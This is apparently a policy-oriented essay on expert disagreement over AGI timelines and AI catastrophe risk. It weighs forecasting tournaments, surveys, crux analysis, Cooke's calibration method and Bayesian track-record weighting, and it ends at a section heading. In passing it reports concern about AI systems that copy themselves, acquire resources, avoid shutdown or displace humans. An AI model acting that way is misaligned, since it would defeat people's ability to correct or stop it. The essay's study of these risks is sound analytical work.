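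The groups agreed on much that an outsider might expect them to disagree about. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outdo human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups were also close on the chance that AI would cause at least one of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median estimate was 30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group.

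The ratio between the concerned group's probability estimate and the sceptics' shrinks from roughly 200:1 to 4:3 when the period is long enough and the list of disasters broad enough. Most of the concerned group's probability falls before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. The median member of the concerned group expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

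For an official comparing dates for AGI, those 405 years are perhaps the most useful result. Both groups expect AI that can do nearly all cognitive work to arrive this century, but they disagree about what happens after that and how fast. Some sceptics argued that causing severe harm would also take strong physical abilities, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people. Rosenberg and colleagues also list disagreements over how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

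The thousand-year figures need some caution, because many participants in both groups stressed that they had no confident view of such distant events, and because it is easier to agree on 30% or 40% for a broad category than for a precise scenario. The sceptics did not dismiss the risk. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity ought to produce the same policy response as a 25% chance.

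### Putting a value on a crux

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the main dispute. The Institute wanted questions that would mostly resolve by 2030. To value a crux, you need three numbers from each person: the chance that the event happens, their forecast on the main question if it does, and their forecast if it doesn't.

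In the earlier example, Ana gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and Ben gives it 20%. Their proposed crux is whether any company will have AI running all of its model research by the end of 2028. Ana puts the chance of that at 50%, and Ben puts it at 10%.

| | Ana's chance of AGI by 2035 | Ben's chance of AGI by 2035 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| If a company does it | 70% | 47% | 23 points |
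| If no company does | 50% | 17% | 33 points |

Each person's two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is, must average to their present forecast. For Ben that is 0.1 × 47% + 0.9 × 17% = 20%. He can't expect the news to raise or lower his forecast on average, because then he should change it now. But he has a 10% chance of rising 27 points and a 90% chance of falling 3, so he can expect to move 5.4 points on average. Ana will move 10 points either way. This expected movement is the crux's *value of information* to each of them, and it would be zero for anyone who gave the same forecast in both rows.

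Rosenberg and colleagues have a separate measure, the *value of discrimination*, for how much learning the answer would change the gap between two people. The expected gap afterwards is 0.5 × 23 + 0.5 × 33 = 28 points by Ana's probabilities and 32 by Ben's. The average is 30, so resolving this crux should close about a quarter of the gap.

Ana and Ben also each expect the other's estimate to move toward their own. Ben thinks the event is unlikely, so he expects Ana's estimate to fall to 52% on average, while Ana expects Ben's to rise to 32%. This may be one reason people on both sides of the AGI dispute sound so sure that events will soon prove them right.

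The real cruxes would close far less of the disagreement than Ana and Ben's. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

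Some questions mattered more to individuals. At least half of each group had a question whose answer would be at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether AI would cause the catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who starts with a 25% forecast of catastrophe and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. Learning the answer would, on average, remove about 5% of that person's uncertainty, as measured by entropy, the usual measure in information theory.

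The groups also ranked different questions highest. Concerned participants chose questions about research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Settling one group's main uncertainty would often not change the other group's view. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many commonly debated abilities were poor cruxes for both groups.

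One of the more informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mostly because people would take such a change among colleagues they trust as a sign of surprising new information.

The 5% is unsurprising, because a question that could close most of the gap would be hard to find in principle. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who had such a question would probably disagree less already. Several cruxes together might close more of the gap than one does, but their answers are likely to be correlated, and nobody asked the participants how they would react to particular combinations.

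### Whether the sceptics just haven't read the arguments

People who worry about AI often suspect that sceptics don't know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether people more familiar with the arguments are more concerned. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Of those, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He had reached most of the safety researchers through the fellowship programme that funded his work.

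Respondents rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw advanced AI as more like an uncontrollable agent, or a new species, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about safety research and wanted AGI sooner.

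The statement that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI bears directly on dates. Only 27% agreed with it. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.6, academics 2.4 and people in industry 2.3. Someone who thinks AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet will naturally give a later date than someone who thinks scaling up existing methods is enough. The statement is therefore a promising crux for the official to put to advisers.

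Familiarity and concern are linked, but only weakly. Instrumental convergence is the idea that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The difference was bigger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

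Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the literature. The causation could easily run the other way, because people who are already worried read about what worries them, and some make it their job. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and, given their work, are likely to be worried, could produce much of this small correlation on their own. It could also be that neither causes the other, since someone who enjoys long theoretical arguments may both read more of them and find them more convincing.

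Field's survey included a small experiment. He randomly assigned respondents one of four passages to read, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and then asked for their views again. Their opinions shifted too little to distinguish the change from chance. But five minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with a subject, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

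The adversarial collaboration is better evidence of what real exposure does. Its sceptics hardly changed their views after a median of 80 hours' work. They were superforecasters, who are an unusual group, and a typical machine-learning researcher might respond differently. Still, the official shouldn't expect a good reading list to persuade a sceptical adviser, or discount a sceptic's view merely because a believer says the sceptic hasn't done the reading. The official can find out in a short conversation whether the adviser can state the opposing argument properly.

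### Disagreement about what AI will do to the economy

Advisers who agree about how fast AI will progress can still disagree about its effects, and a labour ministry has to plan for both the pace and the effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers asked 69 economists and 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for forecasts of economic growth, employment and other outcomes under each.

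They then used the law of total variance, a formula that splits the overall spread of a set of forecasts into parts. In a made-up example of theirs, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% a year if it happens and 2% otherwise. Another gives it a 10% chance, with growth of 6% or 2.4%. These two differ mainly about AI. Disagreement over whether rapid progress will happen makes up 11% of the total variance, while disagreement over what would follow makes up only 3%. (The rest is each forecaster's own uncertainty.)

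The answers from real experts looked nothing like that.

| Share of total variance | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert's uncertainty about AI's effects | 79.1% | 69.1% | 44.7% |
| Disagreement about AI's effects | 15.5% | 26.3% | 51.5% |
| Each expert's uncertainty about AI progress | 5.1% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

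"Effects" here means whatever happens to the economy at a given speed of AI progress, including recessions, ageing populations and everything else that affects growth. Even so, if all the experts agreed on how likely rapid progress is, almost all of their disagreement about the labour force in 2050 would remain.

The reason is that most of them didn't expect rapid progress to make much difference. The median economist forecast growth of 3.3% in 2030 with rapid progress and 2.0% with slow progress. A gap that small can't produce much variance, however strongly people disagree about which scenario is coming. Someone who expects rapid progress to bring growth of 20% or 30% a year will say that the experts are wrong about this, and that the speed of progress matters enormously. The variance table can't settle who is right, but it gives the official a reason to ask every adviser a separate question: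 "If you turned out to be right about AGI, what would happen to jobs?"

### A narrower dispute

On 27 November 2026, Patel recorded a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. He had expected a debate, but he writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that they agreed on far more than he thought they would.

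Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel gives Erdil's figure as around 20%, though in the conversation Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years.

Erdil traced the gap to a single idea, the "software-only singularity". Even if the world's supply of AI chips and of data from outside AI stayed fixed, better AI systems would find more efficient ways to use them, which would produce better systems again. The question is whether this loop fizzles out early or keeps going through many factors of ten. If it keeps going, the world might get something like ten years of normal progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give that a high probability.

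Kokotajlo starts from his team's forecast that companies will probably automate AI research in 2027. He argues that progress will probably speed up a lot after that, and that AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, will disappear fairly quickly. He is somewhat uncertain about the speed-up.

Both men called this a modest difference in probability, and in terms of evidence it is. To move from 20% to 50%, someone would need evidence only four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. Starting from 10%, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely. A year of watching AI systems do research could provide evidence that strong, for or against. Private information doesn't seem to be the cause of the disagreement, since the one who works at a leading AI company is the more sceptical. They appear to differ over how far to extrapolate from a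 feedback loop that nobody has yet seen run to completion, partly because they read the evidence differently and partly because they started with different prior beliefs.

Erdil has also changed his forecast. Patel's earlier interview with him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu opened on the topic of AGI taking another three decades. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. They agree that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan, and that the US should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty. They also discussed how kindly AI systems would treat us if they vastly outnumbered and outthought us, which Patel calls another important crux.

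Something similar happened between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay in which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* in June 2025. That November, authors from both camps jointly listed their points of agreement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should require more transparency and learn to track the industry.

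Narayanan and Kokotajlo still disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is coming soon. Narayanan still doubts it, but a year later he described a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors with no people involved, as a more important target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. Kokotajlo expects this same loop in 2027. Officials could watch for it without first deciding which of them is right.

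### Whether the disagreement is deep

Some disputes go on because the parties have no common way of settling them. The philosopher Robert Fogelin called these deep disagreements in his 1985 paper *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*. He held that ordinary argument works only when people share background beliefs and procedures for resolving differences. Two people who disagree about the height of a building, for example, can both accept a tape measure. When people don't share that background, as he thought was the case with abortion, each side can be careful, consistent and free of prejudice and still have no argument that the other has reason to accept. Whether a disagreement is deep doesn't depend on how heated or stubborn the parties are.

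Parts of the AGI dispute rest on different starting assumptions and standards of evidence. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. No experiment can show which comparison is right for AI. The concerned group also gave weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone forecast the future. Offering the sceptics another one would assume that these arguments are useful, which is the point in dispute. If two sides share no standard at all, the official can't treat one side's confidence as evidence for the other, and would have to choose between their starting assumptions directly.

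But the parties share many standards. They express their views as probabilities, accept the same scoring rules, and could jointly write questions that both sides agreed to be judged by. The sceptics would change their minds if they saw AI systems display dangerous abilities, and the concerned group would worry less if years went by without any. Fogelin's cases have nothing comparable. People also switch sides, or at least change their views substantially, as Patel did within three months and Erdil did over a longer period.

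The dispute about AGI's date is therefore shallow in Fogelin's sense, however wide it is. Time will settle it, and some of the evidence should arrive within a year or two. The dispute about catastrophe by 2100 is deeper, because the best crux anyone found would close 5% of the disagreement by 2030 and nobody can wait for the final answer. Advisers often switch from one dispute to the other without noticing. An official who asks "What would you expect to see by the end of next year if you were wrong?" will usually get a specific answer about dates. If advisers answer the same question about catastrophe only by restating how they think the world works, more debate between them probably won't help much.

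## Judging each group by its forecasting record

When more debate won't help, an official can still check who has been right before. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He compares the novice to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

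Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can use in a similar way:

1. The arguments each expert gives, and how well each of them answers the other's.
2. Whether further experts agree with one side.
3. What other experts think of the two, including the judgements that lie behind degrees and jobs.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their past record of being right or wrong.

Of the signs officials can use to judge an adviser, arguments are plentiful but the easiest to fake. A novice who can't follow the technical steps tends to judge the performance instead, and an adviser who replies quickly and confidently may just have had more practice at debating. Agreement among experts means less when they have all relied on one source. Credentials show that someone can build AI systems, which is a different skill from predicting how those systems will develop. A financial interest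 is a reason to trust an adviser less, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

A forecasting record is harder to dispute when anyone can check the outcomes. In Goldman's example, a novice can't follow the astronomy behind a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Some predictions about AI are similarly easy to check, such as whether a system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Predictions about the share of a company's code that AI writes are harder to check, because the answer depends on what you count and only the company has the figures.

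Goldman also holds that an expert must know a substantial number of truths about the subject, so being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough. Perhaps nobody meets this standard for predicting when AGI will arrive.

### The 2022 tournament

The fairest comparison between groups comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which led to the later eight-week collaboration between sceptics and concerned participants. In the tournament, 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time, years before anyone knew the answers. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes in AI.

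| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes the same mistake in an earlier set of commissioned forecasts for MATH and MMLU, where the true scores landed in the far upper tail of what the forecasters had thought possible.

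Both groups overestimated progress on green technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts' forecasts of the carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines were 60 times the actual amount, and superforecasters' were 32 times. Experts predicted more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. The experts in the two fields were different people, but the pattern suggests that the AI experts' better results may be partly due to specialists' general optimism about their own fields.

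Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be chance. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant was also less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An official should still ask every adviser how and why their forecast differs from a continuation of the current trend.

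The tournament's organisers wanted to know whether accurate short-range forecasters hold a particular view of long-run dangers. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. Participants who had forecast well up to 2025 were no more likely to be sceptical than worried.

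### A survey of people who expected AGI soon

Forecasters might do better over one year than over three. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and most respondents came through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

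| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
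| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are good forecasts of benchmark scores, although some people had an advantage. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to almost 72%. People who answered after that had much smaller increases left to predict.

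Staff of the AI Futures Project took part too. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists Jonas Vollmer as 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen as 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo as 41st. These are strong results, but the list includes only staff who agreed to be named, and the project's Eli Lifland, who kept his own score anonymous, chose the scoring method and decided how the questions had turned out. On the questions where the three did worst, they had predicted too much progress.

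In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on forecasting as people who expected it later. Those with later dates did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are easier to check than most because *AI 2027* makes so many dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of progress, where 100% means as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. They estimated the overall pace at about 65%, meaning that progress that takes 12 months in the scenario took about 18 in reality. In July 2026, they raised the estimate to about 75% based on newer data.

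The average includes some large misses in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-Bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was predicted to be $18 billion and was about $20 billion. For the length of coding task that AI can complete, the result depends on which prediction you use, because the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model the graph was supposed to be based on.

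Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work and had some choice of method. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, they chose the less flattering method and published the data. Most of their descriptions of future AI products were also accurate.

The scenario was also the path they thought most likely, and it ran earlier than their median forecasts, so the fact that events are running behind it does not show that those medians were too early. Their medians have since moved a lot. In February 2026, Lifland's date for AI that fully automates coding was the early 2030s. By November, he and his colleagues thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably exist in 2027.

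### Todd's scoring of the past 18 months

Todd (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranking the groups by their forecasting accuracy between early 2025 and October 2026, the period when AI moved fastest. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

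Revenue is one of his clearest examples. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, has its leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual revenue was around $65 billion a year.

Todd also criticizes his own forecasts. On LEAP, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores, but models reached 94% in September 2026. He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the acceleration didn't last. He also misread low scores. When a score climbs steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress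 as going from 10% to 20%, so a model at 4% may be much closer to 20% than it looks.

His choice of questions affects the ranking. He was mainly checking his own predictions, most of which concerned benchmarks and revenue, where nearly everyone's forecasts had been too low. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed also included questions on which forecasts had been too high, such as public concern and SWE-Bench, and a ranking that gave those more weight would look less one-sided. He also has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, which critics dismissed as company hype, and his scoring vindicates it. Finally, 18 months of unusually rapid progress will make anyone who leans towards fast forecasts look good, whatever their skill.

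Still, the numbers are public and agree with those from the 2022 tournament, which was much better designed. It is safe to conclude that superforecasters and most experts have underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance.

### An open problem in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down.

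How wrong the researchers were depends on how much probability they gave to an early date, not just on their median. If they thought a solution was equally likely each year and 50% likely by 2054, they gave about a 4% chance of one by September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of one by the end of 2027, so he did little better.

Experts had disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted this sort of progress in July 2025, when the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus did better when he predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.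 *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades dozens of public forecasts, marks that prediction correct.

The researchers' answer about mathematics also fits badly with a survey of a different sample of the same profession a year earlier. That sample expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047, seven years before the 2054 date for this one task. The maths result therefore casts doubt on how carefully respondents to these surveys work out a timetable. It is weaker evidence that AGI will come 27 years early, because mathematics is unusually easy for machines to practise on. A computer can check a proof, but it can't check most office work in the same way.

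### Near misses by company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably took the claim to cover only Anthropic and concluded that it probably hadn't come true even there. *2025 in AI predictions* also marks the claim false, and objects that lines of code are the wrong measure. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the claim a year after the prediction, expecting to find it funny, but judged that Amodei had been oversimplifying more than wrong.

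Todd's rule of thumb, based on such cases, is that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, he expects it to take six to 18. An error of up to a year is small for an official who plans several years ahead, and much smaller than the researchers' 27 years.

However, this record is much less reliable than the tournament's. Company leaders chose what to predict instead of answering a fixed list of questions, and people remember the predictions that came true or failed amusingly. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a prediction that a small company called HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025, but nobody now cites it as evidence of what insiders know. Leaders also have some control over whether their predictions come true. Amodei, for example, can tell his engineers to use AI for more of their code.

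### How quickly the LEAP panel changed its mind

Errors matter less if forecasters learn from them quickly. LEAP can be used to check whether they do, because it surveyed the same people in summer 2025 and spring 2026 about how much AI will affect society by 2040.

They had plenty to learn from in between. In a wave that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on the hard section of a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the results came out. (A reader's comment under the article points out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them.)

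Yet the experts' average forecast of AI's effect on society barely rose. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of the panelists who answered both times raised their forecast by more than a point, but 11% lowered theirs by as much. Since so many people lowered their forecasts while results kept exceeding expectations, much of the movement is probably noise. Superforecasters, who had been further off on AI benchmarks, moved about twice as far as the experts. In 2025 the level they most often rated most likely was a "technology of the decade", comparable to credit cards, and by the following spring it was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity.

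The panelists who barely moved have a reasonable defence. The question was about society in 2040, and someone who expects companies to adopt AI slowly has little reason to revise a forecast because of a programming test. But if AGI were close, such slow revision would leave most of this panel still giving dates around mid-century when officials needed to act. Lifland's example shows the opposite risk, since anyone who had based a plan on his February forecast would have had to discard it by November.

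### Turning a record into a weight

A forecasting record is most useful when the official can convert it into a number. Suppose one group gave an event a 60% chance, another gave it 20%, and the event happened. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the first group is the better guide should triple, because it gave the event three times the probability that the second group did. An official who started out trusting them equally, at 1 to 1, should now be at 3 to 1, or 75% against 25%. If the event had not happened, the odds would have moved to 1 to 2, because the first group gave that outcome a 40% chance and the second gave it 80%.

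Suppose a second event, with the same two forecasts, also happened. Multiplying again to get 9 to 1 is correct only if the events are independent, meaning that learning the first outcome would not have changed either group's forecast for the second.

Benchmark results often depend on a single underlying trend, so the odds should be multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups would have given the later event after seeing the earlier one. In an extreme case, both events are certain if AI progress stays fast and impossible if it slows, and the first group gives fast progress 60% while the second gives it 20%. After the first event, both groups know that progress was fast and give the second event 100%, so the ratio for that event is 1 to 1 and the odds remain at 3 to 1. Most real cases fall between this one and full independence. If the first event moved the first group to 80%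 on the second event and the second group to 50%, the ratio would be 1.6 and the odds would become 4.8 to 1.

For the four AI outcomes in the tournament, the experts' probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, the odds in the experts' favour would be the product of these ratios, 65 to 1, but if they all came from one trend, the odds would be about 3 to 1. Three of the four are test scores for language models in the same few years and the other is a mathematics competition, so the true figure is surely much nearer to 3 than to 65.

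### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a more systematic procedure in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Analysts have used it to study volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents, where data are scarce and experts disagree.

Each expert answers the main question and a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For every question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 seed questions, the truth should fall below the low figure about once, between the low and middle figures about nine times, between the middle and high figures about nine times, and above the high figure about once. Here is how two invented advisers, Carla and Dev, might do on 20 questions about AI progress.

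| Where the truth fell | Ideal | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Between middle and high | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Above the high figure | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.01 |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the ideal pattern by chance. For each of the four rows, we multiply the share *s* of answers by ln(*s*/*p*), where *p* is the ideal share. We then add the results and multiply the total by twice the number of questions, which gives 0.9 for Carla and 11.2 for Dev. A standard chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom converts these to calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.01.

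Cooke also scores how informative the answers are. An adviser who says AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2300 may be perfectly calibrated but is of little use, so narrower ranges earn a higher score. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, and anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight. Even if Dev's ranges earned him twice Carla's information score, her weight would be about 40 times his, and with a cut-off of 0.05 he would get none.

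Cooke's method, like simple multiplication, treats each question as independent evidence, which can be a mistake with AI forecasts. All five of Dev's bad surprises may have had one cause, such as the arrival in late 2024 of models that reason at length before answering. If so, they should count as one mistake, which leaves 16 questions and raises his calibration score from 0.01 to 0.52. An official using Cooke's method should therefore draw the seed questions from many areas, including chip supply, regulation, hiring and company spending as well as test scores. LEAP could supply them as its questions resolve, and the Forecasting Research Institute already plans to examine what its most accurate panelists believe about other topics.

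Weighting by record can also go wrong when forecasters do it to each other. In *Track Records*, Huang simulates a community of scientists who are estimating how biased a coin is. Each scientist tosses the coin and can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. In one version they only rank each other, while in another they also move towards the opinions of those with the best records. The scientists in the second version ended up less accurate, and their community was worse at recognising the real experts, because everyone settled too early on the views of a few people. After a year in which forecasts of fast progress did well, many forecasters will be copying the people who made them. The official should therefore use predictions that people made before they knew whose record was best.

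### From test scores to AGI dates

All of these records cover short-range questions, but the official wants to know about AGI. Forecasting skill can carry over poorly from one subject to another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research showing that superforecasters stay accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, yet in the tournament they gave an average probability of less than 10% to the AI outcomes that occurred. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark comparing AI systems with superforecasters, the questions resolved so far mostly have short horizons and plenty of data behind them, while the longer-range ones are still open.

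A more basic difficulty is that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil long expected full automation to be decades away because he doubted that benchmark scores were good evidence about it, so he didn't need to predict slow progress on benchmarks. If both men give a test score the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result can't favour either of them. This probably explains why forecasters with early and late AGI dates did equally well in the 2025 survey. The AI Futures Project's respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their accuracy doesn't favour 2030 over later dates, because the respondents who gave later dates were just as accurate, though the AI Futures Project noted that a naive reader might conclude that the world is on course for 2030.

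Effects on the economy should separate the two camps better, and here the record is mixed. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, which is also what someone who expects AGI late would have predicted. But people's use of AI at work has grown faster than the LEAP panel expected, reaching 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025 against a typical forecast of 4%. Even the enthusiasts in the 2025 survey underestimated revenue by half. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of that error. Many of them assumed revenue would grow by up to a factor of three, which from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

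The two results are compatible, because $100 billion a year is a very large sum for two young companies but only about a third of one per cent of US output. Revenue could beat every forecast for another year or two before it showed up clearly in national statistics, so the lack of an effect on GDP so far is weak evidence that AGI will arrive late.

For questions about what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, an official could reasonably give people who have forecast faster progress three times the weight of those who forecast slower progress. A much higher ratio would count one trend several times. For AGI dates the advantage should be far smaller, perhaps three to two, since the only two direct tests found no link between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range views. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, but the AI Futures Project already factors that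 into its own forecasts, so the official shouldn't push the project's dates back further for it.

One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. A group that gives low probabilities to dramatic events can therefore look right for years without gaining much evidence that it is.

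## Allowing for bias, selection and inside information

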